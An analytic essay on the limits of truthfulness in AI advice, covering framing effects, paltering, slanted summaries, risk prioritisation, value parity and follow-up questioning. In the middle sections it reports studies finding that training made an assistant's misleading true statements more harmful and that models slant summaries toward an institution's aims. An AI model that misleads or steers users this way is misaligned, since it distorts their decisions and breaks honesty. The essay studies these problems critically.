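Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read the same options described as deaths, so that either 400 people would die or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Among those who read about lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, compared with 22 per cent of those who read about deaths.

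Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters less to them than the one before. Suppose that saving *x* lives feels worth √*x*, and losing *x* lives feels as bad as −√*x*. Saving 200 people for certain then scores 14.1 and the gamble scores 8.2, so people choose the certain option. Losing 400 people for certain scores −20 and the gamble scores −16.3, so they choose to gamble. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but people judge the first against a reference point of everybody dying and the second against one of everybody living.

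A critic could object that the two versions are not quite equivalent in ordinary conversation, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might assume that some of them survive too. There is less room for this objection in an experiment on lung cancer treatment by McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked patients with other conditions, graduate students and physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choosing between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

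| Out of 100 patients | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 alive, 10 dead | 68 alive, 32 dead | 34 alive, 66 dead |
| Radiation | 100 alive, 0 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18 per cent of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read the death figures. They suggest that avoiding a 10 per cent risk of immediate death looks more impressive than raising survival from 90 to 100 per cent. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

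### Why truth leaves the description open

Every description of a choice puts something first, measures outcomes against some reference point, and usually treats one course of action as the default. An adviser can report six facts in 720 different orders. A shop that charges less for cash can call the difference a cash discount or a credit-card surcharge. The credit-card industry once lobbied for the term "discount" because customers object less to missing a discount than to paying a surcharge.

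One argument is that a rule against falsehood does not settle how an adviser should describe a choice, because several descriptions can be complete and true. If a person would choose differently after hearing two of these descriptions, the adviser's wording determines the decision. Calibration does not help, because a forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of survival also gives a 10 per cent chance of death, and either both forecasts are calibrated or neither is.

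The argument does not show that the effect is always large. Someone with a firm preference will choose the same option whatever the wording, as most respondents in the cancer experiment presumably would have done. But an adviser with no wish to influence anyone must still use some wording, and its habits of speech can steer people just as a deliberate strategy can. A doctor's habits affect one practice, while an AI system's could affect many more patients. If a single system advised 10,000 patients who responded as the experiment's respondents did, about 1,800 would choose radiation if it always quoted survival rates, and about 4,400 if it always quoted death rates.

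One remedy is to convert every description into a standard form, which Tversky and Kahneman call a *canonical representation*, before anyone decides. If every hospital quoted survival rates, for instance, patients would all respond to the same description. But somebody would have to pick the standard, and quoting survival rates would favour surgery, so the choices would be consistent but not necessarily better.

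### Giving both descriptions

An adviser can avoid picking a single standard by giving both versions and asking whether the person's choice changes. If a patient prefers surgery on both sets of figures, the wording probably isn't the reason. If the preference changes, the patient has learned that it was less settled than it seemed. Broad truthfulness arguably already supports giving both versions, since it requires an adviser to be clear and informative. The rule against misleading people does not support it, because neither version is misleading on its own.

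Sometimes describing a choice in a second way shows which option is better. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain and a gamble and the other between a sure loss and a gamble. The pair of options that 73 per cent picked gave a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent picked the pair that gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better whether you win or lose. When another group saw the two pairs already added up, everybody chose the better one. An adviser that does this addition helps people choose without giving them any new facts.

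The disease problem has no such resolution. People who notice that their preference depends on the wording usually want to be consistent, but they may not know which preference to give up. Tversky and Kahneman suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?", so that people choose the description that best matches how they will experience the outcome. For the cancer patient, an adviser could state the trade-off directly. Out of 100 patients, 10 die during or soon after surgery, but 12 more are alive after five years than with radiation. The patient can then weigh the early risk against the later benefit.

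The method is imperfect even as a test. In the disease and cancer experiments, each person read only one version. A patient who reads both may repeat the first answer just to seem consistent, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it looks. The order of the versions may also affect the answers.

Giving both descriptions also gives the reader more to take in. If a decision depends on five figures, each of which can be stated in two ways, there are 32 combinations, and nobody will read them all. A table with survivors and deaths side by side avoids this but still doubles the number of figures. Tversky and Kahneman accept that it can be reasonable to act on the first description available when exploring others would take too much effort. That is surely right for choosing a restaurant, but a second column of figures is worth the reader's time when the decision is about cancer treatment.

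### When the user's wording changes the advice

The way users frame a question can also change an AI system's advice. This differs from accepting a user's false assumption, because both framings are accurate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. They described the same chance of success either as a gain, such as a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome, or as a loss, such as a 40 per cent chance of not getting it. Seven models then answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

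The answer changed with the wording in 32 per cent of cases, ranging from 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33 per cent. Only 0.6 per cent of cases flipped between "yes" and "no". Most often, a model gave an uncertain answer when the wording described success and advised against the action when it described failure. In a smaller test with three of the models, repeated questions with identical wording produced different answers in only 7 per cent of comparisons, so random variation does not explain the result.

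Telling a model to look past the wording was only partly effective. When Zhang and colleagues instructed the three models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them, the share of changed answers fell from 34 to 23 per cent. When they put both probabilities in the question, it fell to 7 per cent, about the same as the random variation. An AI company could add the probabilities automatically before the model sees the question, with almost no burden on the user.

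Extra information about the options may also help, but less reliably. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models choices between a safe and a risky option, much like the disease problem. With no further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording emphasised losses. When the models could read up to four short cards about matters such as cost, timing and side effects, the gap narrowed in most cases. But with four cards it was still 32 points for Llama 4 Maverick, and for GPT-4o-mini it had grown from 60 to 66. Most cards gave reasons to avoid the risky option, so some of the improvement may have come from their content rather than from weaker framing effects.

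Most of the models in that study were older, and all answered without a separate reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve, though GPT-5, which is built to reason before it answers, was still quite susceptible in Zhang and colleagues' test of advice.

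A defender of truthfulness can argue that calibration addresses part of this problem. If a system answers "no" to one description and "uncertain" to an equivalent one, at least one answer expresses the wrong degree of confidence. Developers who want calibrated recommendations therefore have a reason to remove the inconsistency, and they can detect it without knowing the right answer. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a consistent system can still give bad advice. A system can also judge the options consistently and still steer the patient's choice by describing them in survival rates.

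### Misleading with true statements

Paltering works almost as well as lying, at least in the short run. In an experiment in *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), 80 students each played the owner of land worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer, played by a trained member of the research team, planned to develop it commercially but came from a company known for housing. When asked about commercial plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered with true but misleading answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before".

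Among sellers who had heard the truth, 92 per cent believed that the buyer planned commercial development, compared with 8 per cent after paltering and 3 per cent after a lie. Sellers who knew the truth would accept an average of $53.6 million, compared with $46.5 million after paltering and $45.2 million after a lie. The difference between the last two prices was not statistically significant. Sellers trusted all the buyers about equally until they learned the facts, after which their trust in buyers who had lied or paltered fell sharply.

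People may also be more willing to mislead with true statements than to lie. In another experiment, participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Some could tell the buyer how smoothly it drove and how well it had started in the cold, and 71 per cent of them did so instead of admitting the fault. Others could claim that it had never had problems, and 55 per cent of them did, even though the lie offered a better chance of a sale. Participants considered the true but misleading answer more ethical.

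Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, later faced allegations that she manipulated data in other studies. She denies them. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data, three of her four co-authors state that she collected data only for a separate survey of executives, not for the experiments described here.

The buyer's answer about residential property would satisfy narrow truthfulness but violate broad truthfulness. Paltering therefore doesn't show that an AI can mislead people while meeting the broad standard, though someone has to detect paltering to enforce that standard.

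AI systems may learn to palter, or mislead with true statements, from ordinary training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an AI assistant in a marketplace before and after the usual training on human feedback, and estimated how much different kinds of misleading statements harmed users' decisions. Before the training, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm. Afterwards, paltering became more harmful, while vague "weasel words" became less so. A developer who checked only for false statements would have missed this change.

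A system can also slant a complete set of facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The models wrote one neutral summary of each scenario and another on behalf of an institution with a goal such as attracting more customers or students. The instructions did not ask for slant, and a model could have openly recommended the institution's choice while reporting the facts evenly.

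The institution's goal had almost no effect on which facts the models included. Even Llama 3.1 8B, whose selection changed most, favoured the institution by only about one extra fact in every 11 summaries. But favourable facts tended to move towards the front, and every model changed its wording. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". An AI judge scored each mention of a fact as −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether the wording hurt the institution's goal, was neutral or helped it. The average score rose by between 0.15 and 0.30. A rise of 0.2 is equivalent to one mention in five changing from neutral to favourable. The study shows that models slant their summaries, but it did not test whether readers decided differently, so it does not show how much harm this does.

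"Just $8,900" falls between equivalent framing and paltering. The number is right, and "just" suggests that the sum is small, which is hardly a false statement but is a poor description for a family with $9,000 in savings. An evaluator who called it misleading would have to name the false belief it creates, and there may not be one. Broad truthfulness covers such cases only if "misleading" includes giving facts the wrong weight, and evaluators will often disagree about the right weight.

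### Checking statements and checking the whole

Automatic fact-checkers often split a text into small claims and check each one. This works well when the claims are arithmetical. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that checked financial claims against company filings and accepted none of 600 incorrect ones, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92. But the survey warns that splitting a text can keep each claim true while losing what the claims implied together.

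*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents deceptive texts that contain only true statements, rearranged so that readers infer the wrong causes. Suppose a dam's operators opened the gates because the water was rising. A report that mentions the open gates first and the rising water second could suggest that the operators caused the flood. A checker that verifies each sentence separately would find no error. The paper proposes a method that also checks the order of events. It would catch this report, but not one that presents a misleading selection of facts in the right order.

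Checking the logic more carefully does not solve the problem either. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that a claim may follow validly from true premises and still lead readers to a conclusion that those premises do not support. To catch such claims, a checker would need to predict what people will infer, which depends on psychology as well as logic.

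Forethought's *Design Sketches: Collective Epistemics* (December 2025) proposes tests that try to do this. These public *epistemic virtue evals* would score AI systems on qualities such as calibration, clarity, thoroughness and resistance to flattery. Journalists and other users could consult the rankings, which would give developers a reason to improve. The evaluators would sometimes change their methods so developers could not simply train their systems to pass a fixed test.

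One of these tests would score a "pedantic mode", in which none of a system's individual statements is even ambiguously misleading or false. An evaluating program would use the question, context and answer to list the "claims a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model". It would then check each claim against sources and penalise statements that a reader could interpret as a false claim.

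Because the program would assess the answer together with the question, it could catch some paltering. "We have only ever developed residential property before" is true, but as a reply to a question about commercial plans it suggests that the buyer has none. Whether the program would catch this depends on how careful the imagined reader is. A very careful reader would notice that the buyer had not answered and would infer nothing, so the reply would pass. Most of the sellers in the experiment were not that careful. A test of advice for the public would work better if it assumed a hurried reader, though it would then penalise more statements that are fair.

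Even a good pedantic mode would not flag equivalent framings such as "ninety out of 100 patients live through surgery" and "ten die", because neither has a false reading. It would also miss the report on the dam if the program extracted claims only from individual sentences.

Forethought's *flip tests* come closer to catching a slant. An evaluator gives a system two cases that are identical except for which company or political side holds a position, then checks whether the system treats them differently. *JANUS* similarly compares a neutral summary with one written for an institution. Such tests reveal favouritism but not a slant that applies to everyone. A system that quotes survival rates to every patient would pass, however strongly this steered them towards surgery.

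Evaluators can also judge a summary against everything its author knew. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among AI models, an AI judge received all the facts from a news article, along with those that remained after the discussion, and decided whether the remaining facts would seriously mislead a reader. Summaries could mislead even when they kept many facts, particularly if the discussion had dropped caveats or counterevidence. This check considers the summary as a whole, but it requires a complete list of the relevant facts. Such a list is easy to get for a news article, but nobody may have one when the summary is advice on a new technology.

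In the property experiment, researchers checked more directly by asking the sellers what they thought the buyer would do with the land. Developers could similarly ask users what they believe after reading an AI system's advice and compare their answers with the facts. This would detect paltering in any form, provided the evaluators asked about the right belief. It would not detect equivalent framing, because a patient who reads that 90 out of 100 people survive surgery can correctly report that ten die. To detect that effect, developers would have to give different people different descriptions and compare their choices.

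## Misjudging what matters most

An adviser can find every relevant point, word each one fairly, and still put the least important one first. Few people read a long answer with equal attention throughout, so the order of the points and the space given to each affect what people do.

### Two risks and a busy minister

Suppose a health minister has a few minutes to read a briefing on a vaccination campaign. Risk A is a late lorry, which has a 60 per cent chance of happening and would spoil 1,000 doses. Risk B is a power cut at the national cold store, which has a 2 per cent chance of happening and would spoil 500,000. Both probabilities are calibrated. In thousands of doses, the expected losses are:

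- Risk A: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- Risk B: 0.02 × 500 = 10

If the adviser lists the risks by likelihood, the larger problem comes last. A minister who stops reading early will then deal only with the lorry, even though every statement in the briefing is true.

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. The minister can deal with the lorry by phoning the haulier, and there is a 90 per cent chance that a warning will lead to the call. The cold store needs a backup generator, which is more trouble, so the chance that a warning will lead the minister to order one is only 30 per cent. If acting on a warning averts the whole loss, then

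value of mentioning a risk = probability × loss × chance that the warning changes what the minister does

This comes to 0.6 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the lorry and 0.02 × 500 × 0.3 = 3 for the power cut. An adviser that can give only one warning should warn about the power cut.

Other facts could reverse that order. If the adviser needs six minutes to explain the generator and one minute for the lorry, and knows of five more risks like the lorry, it could use the six minutes to mention all six small risks and save 3.24 rather than 3. The calculation also leaves out the generator's price. If that money could have bought 9,000 doses, the value of the warning falls to 3 − 0.3 × 9 = 0.3, less than the value of mentioning the lorry.

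Calibration matters here too, because the order depends on a very small probability. If the true chance of a power cut were 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, mentioning it would be worth only 0.3. Such an error would take a long time to show up in a forecaster's record. Rare disasters can dominate a ranking, but calibration is hardest to check for them. Even if 2 per cent is right, there is a 13 per cent chance that a hundred similar campaigns will pass without a power cut.

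A developer could easily reward the wrong order by accident. On CruxBench's measure, for example, a question that settled whether the lorry would be late would score about seven times higher than one that settled whether the power would fail, because the delay is far more uncertain (0.97 bits) than the power cut (0.14 bits).

The last factor in the formula, the chance that the warning works, raises a different problem. If the minister hates spending money on generators, that chance might be 5 per cent, and the warning's value would fall to 0.5. An adviser that followed the formula would then put the biggest risk second because the minister was unlikely to listen. It would be choosing its statements for their effect, which is what worried Evans and colleagues about AI sales systems, although its purpose here is good. Many ministers would rather see the risks in order of expected loss and decide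 for themselves which to act on.

### What a ranking depends on

To rank the two risks, the adviser has to judge how large their effects are, what goals this minister has, and how to rank those goals if they conflict.

The size of the effects is a factual matter, and truthfulness helps a great deal with it. A broadly truthful adviser has to be informative, so it should give the 500,000 doses as well as the 2 per cent. Calling the lorry "the main risk" to the supply of doses would be false. With both figures, ministers can reorder two risks in their heads. They are unlikely to do so with 40, but the adviser can label its list "in order of expected loss of doses", and an evaluator can then check the order as well as the entries. Truthfulness about magnitudes therefore solves this part of the problem, provided that the adviser knows them.

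The minister's aims are largely a matter of fact too, and the adviser can ask about them. The minister may want to protect as many people as possible, or may have promised that no district will wait for its doses, in which case the late lorry matters more than one would expect from the number of doses. However, people do not always know their own aims. A minister who has never had to choose between coverage and punctuality may answer on the spot and regret it later. An adviser that ranks the risks by that answer will have reported them truthfully but served an aim the minister does not really have.

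How to rank conflicting ends is the most disputed part of the argument, because philosophers disagree about whether such a ranking can be true at all. In the example of the senator's aide who wanted popular bills, an adviser could accurately describe a pandemic bill's effects and the senator's aims without establishing how many votes a given public benefit is worth.

Finnveden gives a reason to think the factual parts matter most when the stakes are highest. In his article for Forethought, he argues that most of the risk of human extinction, like most of the risk of an AI takeover, comes from "unforced errors". The great majority of powerful people want neither outcome, but he thinks many underestimate the danger. If so, they already rank survival above most other things, and accurate beliefs would do much to correct their priorities. He also expects better reasoning tools to help with moral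 questions, for example by showing people the realistic consequences of a principle or the factual disagreements that underlie a moral disagreement.

This is a strong argument for truthful advisers, but it may rely on more agreement about goals than people have. Two leaders can both believe the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent and still disagree about how much economic growth or military advantage to give up to reduce it.

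### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a field experiment in which people had to pick out the useful parts of AI advice for themselves. Between May and November 2023, the researchers surveyed 640 small-business owners in Kenya, including food sellers, farmers and car-wash owners. They gave a random half access, through WhatsApp, to an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half got business training guides.

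The researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue and profit, but the results differed between weaker and stronger businesses. Among owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half beforehand, those with the AI did nearly 10 per cent worse than those without it. In the stronger half, those with the AI may have done over 15 per cent better, although the evidence for this gain is less firm than for the loss.

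The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, with a median of 15 suggestions in each, so the split does not seem to come from the advice they sought. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that stronger owners chose ideas that suited their own business. The owner of a cybercafé began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers. Weaker owners more often followed general suggestions to cut prices or advertise.

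The adviser's design left owners to rank its suggestions themselves. It was instructed to answer each question with three to five numbered strategies, and to give three to five more on any strategy whose number the owner typed in, but not to say which strategy mattered most. An owner could soon have a couple of dozen suggestions, each with an explanation and steps to follow, and no indication of which to try first. The researchers had warned the owners that some advice might be wrong or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about what to use, but this general warning didn't identify the bad suggestions.

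The researchers' explanation is plausible but less well supported than the split itself. When owners described recent changes to their businesses, 41 per cent of the weaker owners without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. But 55 per cent of the stronger owners without the AI mentioned them too, so discounts and advertising are hardly a sign of bad judgement in themselves. They may do more harm to a business that is already struggling, or something else may have caused the losses. The researchers did not assign owners at random to follow particular suggestions, so they could not test this directly.

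The experiment also did not compare a ranked list with an unranked one, or a more truthful adviser with a less truthful one. Otis and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a pool of suggestions, some of which would help a given business and some of which would harm it. If so, part of the problem was bad advice rather than good advice in the wrong order. A defender of truthfulness could fairly add that "cutting your prices will raise your profits" is false when said to an owner whose profits would fall. But to make such claims reliably, the adviser would have needed a good deal of information about each business, and it had only what the owners typed.

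Inexperienced people do not always fare worse with AI. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, mentions a 2025 study by Cao and Bhatia in which AI did more to encourage people to start businesses if they had no managerial experience or advanced business education. The two findings are compatible because starting a business differs from running one profitably. GPT-4 is also a very old model now, and a current one might ask more about the business before suggesting anything.

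The same article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions a case in which a model had to set its own priorities. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, in full charge of a small vending business in its San Francisco office. The model sold some goods at a loss, gave others away and soon made the business unprofitable. The result resembles what Cotton-Barratt calls a smart but not wise plan, whose steps stop serving its goal. However, the case involved one shop and one outdated model, so it is weak evidence of how well today's systems judge what matters.

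### Importance depends on a purpose

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that even science seeks *significant* truths rather than truth alone, because most truths are of no interest to anyone. For example, nobody needs a complete record of where every object in an office has been. As Brown (2010) explains in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, Kitcher thinks significance depends on the interests and history of a particular group.

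Kitcher compares science to map-making. A topographic map shows hills and rivers, an electoral map shows how districts voted, and an underground map distorts distances and leaves out the streets. Each serves its purpose better because it omits nearly everything on the others. Kitcher concludes that no atlas could be ideal for every purpose. He also rejects proposals that science has a goal, such as finding the laws of nature or explaining events objectively, that would settle what is significant for everyone. One reason is that the explanations people need vary so much with the questions they ask.

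An adviser must also select, so it could not produce one list of the most important truths about vaccines for every reader. But what matters most for a given purpose can still be a matter of fact. The underground map is better than the topographic one for a passenger who wants to change trains. Once the adviser knows that the minister wants to protect as many people as possible, it can be right or wrong about which risk matters more.

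In Kitcher's account, most questions get their significance from other questions or from practical goals. The amount of fuel in the cold store's generator matters because it determines whether the doses would survive a power cut, and that matters because the ministry wants to vaccinate people. An adviser can state this chain, and a reader can check each link. If the adviser can't connect a point to anything the minister wants, it can probably leave the point out.

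The chains must end somewhere, and Brown thinks Kitcher's account is weakest at that point. Kitcher ends them either in practical goals or in questions about which people are naturally curious. He challenges other theories of the aim of science by asking why achieving that aim would be valuable, but Brown finds that he has little to say when asked the same about natural curiosity. Brown prefers to start from the concrete situations in which problems arise, an idea taken from the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. Ending the chain is easier in advising than in a theory of science, since an adviser can usually stop at something its user wants. Brown's difficulty returns when the user wants two things that conflict.

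Kitcher does not conclude that people settle such conflicts arbitrarily. He thinks the ideal of value-free science rests on the mistaken belief that value judgements are merely subjective, according to a review of his later book *Science in a Democratic Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

### Ends with no common scale

Suppose the ministry has doses left over and two plans for using them. The village plan would protect 4,000 children in remote places, who are the worst off in the country, while the town plan would protect 7,000 children who are better off. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* questions whether there is an objective answer in cases like this, where helping the worst off conflicts with doing the most good.

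If every child counts equally, the town plan is better. If protecting a village child counts twice as much, the village plan is better, by 8,000 to 7,000. The ranking changes at a weight of 1.75, which a truthful adviser can calculate and report. The ministry would then know exactly what its choice depends on, but not which weight to use.

One view is that there is a correct weight. Queloz calls this *value monism* in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* Monists hold that only one thing, such as well-being, is ultimately valuable, so people can in principle measure everything else by it. *Value pluralists* hold that there are several values, which can conflict and have no common unit.

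A missing unit does not make comparison impossible. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that a lifetime's achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, although no unit measures both. The difficult cases are those in which each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good overall. Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that such options need not be equally good either. The argument runs as follows for the two plans:

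1. The ministry judges that neither plan is better than the other.
2. A new version of the town plan protects 100 more children, so it is better than the old version.
3. The ministry still does not judge the new town plan better than the village plan.
4. If the original plans had been equally good, the extra 100 children would have made the town plan better than the village plan. The original plans were therefore not equally good.

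Chang concludes that the plans are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, used the same kind of argument to conclude that some options cannot be compared at all. Others think that the ministry simply doesn't know which plan is better, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, observes that all these rivals assume that better, worse and equal are the only ways in which two options can compare. The views have different consequences for an adviser:

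| View | What is true of the two plans | What a truthful adviser could say |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but nobody knows which | How likely it thinks each plan is to be better |
| Vagueness | "Better" has no precise enough meaning here | That the answer depends on how the ministry defines "better" |
| Incomparability | No comparison holds | That it cannot rank them |
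| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | That neither is better, and that the ministry has to decide what it stands for |

Someone who favours the ignorance view can reply that 100 children are too few to overcome the ministry's uncertainty. Chang answers with choices about which people can hardly be mistaken. A diner may find neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier, and prefer pie with cream to plain pie, yet still not find the pie with cream tastier than the sorbet. Ignorance does not explain this, because the diner is the authority on what tastes better to them. The argument is weaker for vaccines, because no minister has that kind of authority over what is fair.

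If Chang is right, the adviser may have no true ranking to report until the ministry commits to a plan. In Chang's theory, a person whose reasons are on a par can create a new reason by committing to one of the options, much as people commit to a partner or a cause. A ministry that committed itself to the worst-off children might then have most reason to choose the village plan. But if the adviser had already ranked the town plan first, it could have influenced the commitment that was supposed to determine the ranking. Chang's main examples are personal choices, such as between careers in law and philosophy, and it is unclear whether a government can commit itself in the same sense.

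Queloz adds a reason to expect AI systems to have more trouble with values than with facts, which is that facts support one another. A system that has learned that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York, and can use such connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. If pluralists are right, truths about values are much less connected. It can be true both that the ministry ought to help the worst off and that it ought to protect as many children as possible, even if it can't do both. Neither truth implies which should take priority. Whichever the ministry chooses, it may reasonably regret what it gave up, and that regret is not evidence of a mistake.

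Queloz discusses Kaleido, a system released in 2024 that lists the values at stake in a decision. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations, discards the irrelevant ones, and scores the rest for relevance from 0 to 1. Such a list can remind people of considerations they overlooked. But the researchers trained Kaleido on text from GPT-4, and they acknowledge that the score is close to a prediction of how likely GPT-4 was to mention that value. A minister who treated the scores as measures of importance would make much the same mistake as one who dealt with risks in order of likelihood.

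Better training could produce a system that predicts what people would consider relevant. Queloz argues that the person who acts would still have to decide what is most important to them, because nobody else can draw that conclusion for them. This may well be true, but people can still draw it badly. A minister can make a decision entirely for themselves and still give too much weight to whatever was in that morning's newspapers. An adviser that asked whether this was happening would leave the choice with the minister and might improve it. Whether any adviser can do so without values of its own is part of a wider dispute about wisdom.

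In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing AI systems to recognise hard choices and bring in a person when they face one. Chang argues that a machine may pick at random when it is uncertain or cannot compare its options, but never simply because the options are on a par. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project on such designs that Chang now leads.

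In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) doubts that current designs could do this. Wang argues that AI agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify options that lack a common scale, and that adding human supervision is not enough in many settings. For instance, an agent that makes thousands of small allocations an hour could hardly consult a minister about each one.

Wang's argument is about agents that optimise, and an adviser that writes a briefing has more options. It can rank the risks by expected loss, give the weight at which the village plan ranks above the town plan, and let the ministry choose the weight. But it must first recognise that its ranking depends on such a weight. A system that has learned to count every child equally might present the town plan as simply better, while reporting all the supporting numbers correctly.

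## Asking a truthful system what it left out

If an adviser presents the town plan as simply better, the ministry can ask whether that ranking depends on how much each child counts. A truthful adviser that knows the answer must either admit that the ranking does or refuse to reply. People could ask about any of the four failures in the same way, and keep asking until the adviser revealed what it had left out. If that works, developers need only make their systems truthful, and users can get good guidance by asking for it. This is the strongest reply to the argument, because it accepts that true statements can mislead and offers a simple remedy.

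### Truthfulness amplification

Evans and colleagues propose asking a truthful system follow-up questions to find out whether its earlier statement was misleading or not fully true, a method they call *truthfulness amplification*. One such question is "Would a trusted third-party judge your statement to be misleading?"

This question replaces a vague standard with a prediction. People disagree about what "misleading" means, but a particular judge will reach some verdict, so the system's prediction of it is either true or false. To make the verdict easier to predict, Evans and colleagues imagine a firm called the "AI Auditors" that evaluates conversations and publishes its decisions. If those decisions made it obvious that the Auditors would object to a conversation, a system that denied it would be telling a negligent falsehood.

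In the experiment on land sales, a seller who heard "We have only ever developed residential property before" could have asked whether a neutral lawyer would think the buyer was hiding a commercial plan. A buyer bound to tell the truth would have had to say yes or stay silent. Evans and colleagues hope that most systems would answer because silence would look suspicious.

To detect omissions, they also suggest asking whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. Other questions concern the system itself, such as "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" Evaluators would find those answers harder to check, because without reliable tools for looking inside the system, they could only judge whether its behaviour matched what it said about itself.

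Amplification can also catch honest mistakes. Suppose a medical system gets one answer in ten wrong, and a patient asks three questions that bear on the same point. If the errors are independent, all three answers will be wrong only one time in a thousand. But if the system lacks an idea that all three answers depend on, the errors will occur together. An adviser who thought foul air caused cholera could have answered every question about London's districts consistently and been wrong each time.

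### A standing list of questions

Someone who already suspects an adviser knows roughly what to ask. The ministry buying vaccines suspected nothing, so it would have needed a list of questions to ask before every important decision. A short list could cover all four failures.

| Failure | Question | A true answer in an earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the wrong question | What better question could I ask? | "Which vaccines can our clinics store?" |
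| Leaving out a crucial consideration | What would I most regret not having been told? | Both vaccines will spoil in the clinics' refrigerators |
| Steering by description | Would my choice change under another description? | Perhaps: out of 100 people, 26 more chose radiation after reading death rates than after reading survival rates |
| Misjudging what matters most | Which point matters most for my aim, and what does that depend on? | The power cut, if the aim is to save as many doses as possible |

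The word "most" is important. If the ministry asks only for another relevant fact, the adviser can mention a small difference in price and remain truthful. Let *K* be the set of relevant truths that the adviser knows but has not mentioned, and let *V(s)* be how much the ministry would regret not having heard the statement *s*. As far as the adviser knows, the correct answer to the question about regret is

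*s\** = the statement *s* in *K* with the largest *V(s)*

If the adviser knows about the refrigerators but names the price instead, it has said something false. Narrow truthfulness allows the adviser to omit the refrigerators, but not to answer the question falsely. By contrast, "Is that everything you know about the topic?", one of Evans and colleagues' examples, would achieve little with a very knowledgeable system, because the true answer would nearly always be no.

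Spelled out, the reply rests on five premises:

1. Every gap in the advice has a question whose true answer exposes it.
2. The user can know to ask that question.
3. The question has a definite answer.
4. The system knows the answer.
5. The user can take the answer in and act on it.

### Finding the question

For any missing fact, there is a suitable question, which is whether the fact is true. The ministry could have asked whether its clinics could store the doses. There are also suitable questions for most of the other failures. Even if neither the village plan nor the town plan is better overall, the ministry can ask at what weight the ranking changes.

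However, exposing a gap does not always close it. A cancer patient who learns that the wording affects many people's choices still has to decide which preference to act on. The wording of the adviser's answers to follow-up questions can also steer the patient. The patient can ask about that wording too, but has to stop at some point.

The standing list of questions largely deals with the problem of not knowing what to ask. A user can ask what they would regret without having thought of refrigerators. The list covers only the kinds of failure its author had in mind, but a user can end with "What else should I be asking you?"

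Users would still have to remember the list of questions, and a ministry in a hurry may skip it. Software could attach the questions to every request. The ministry would then get the answers without having to ask, even if the underlying system gave them only in response to questions.

### Questions without a definite answer

A person's regrets about a decision can depend on how they reflect on it afterwards. Suppose the minister chooses the town plan. After a week visiting remote villages, the minister might regret leaving the children there unprotected. After a week studying the national figures, the same minister might be glad to have protected 3,000 more children. If neither way of reflecting is mistaken, the question "What would I most regret?" has no single answer.

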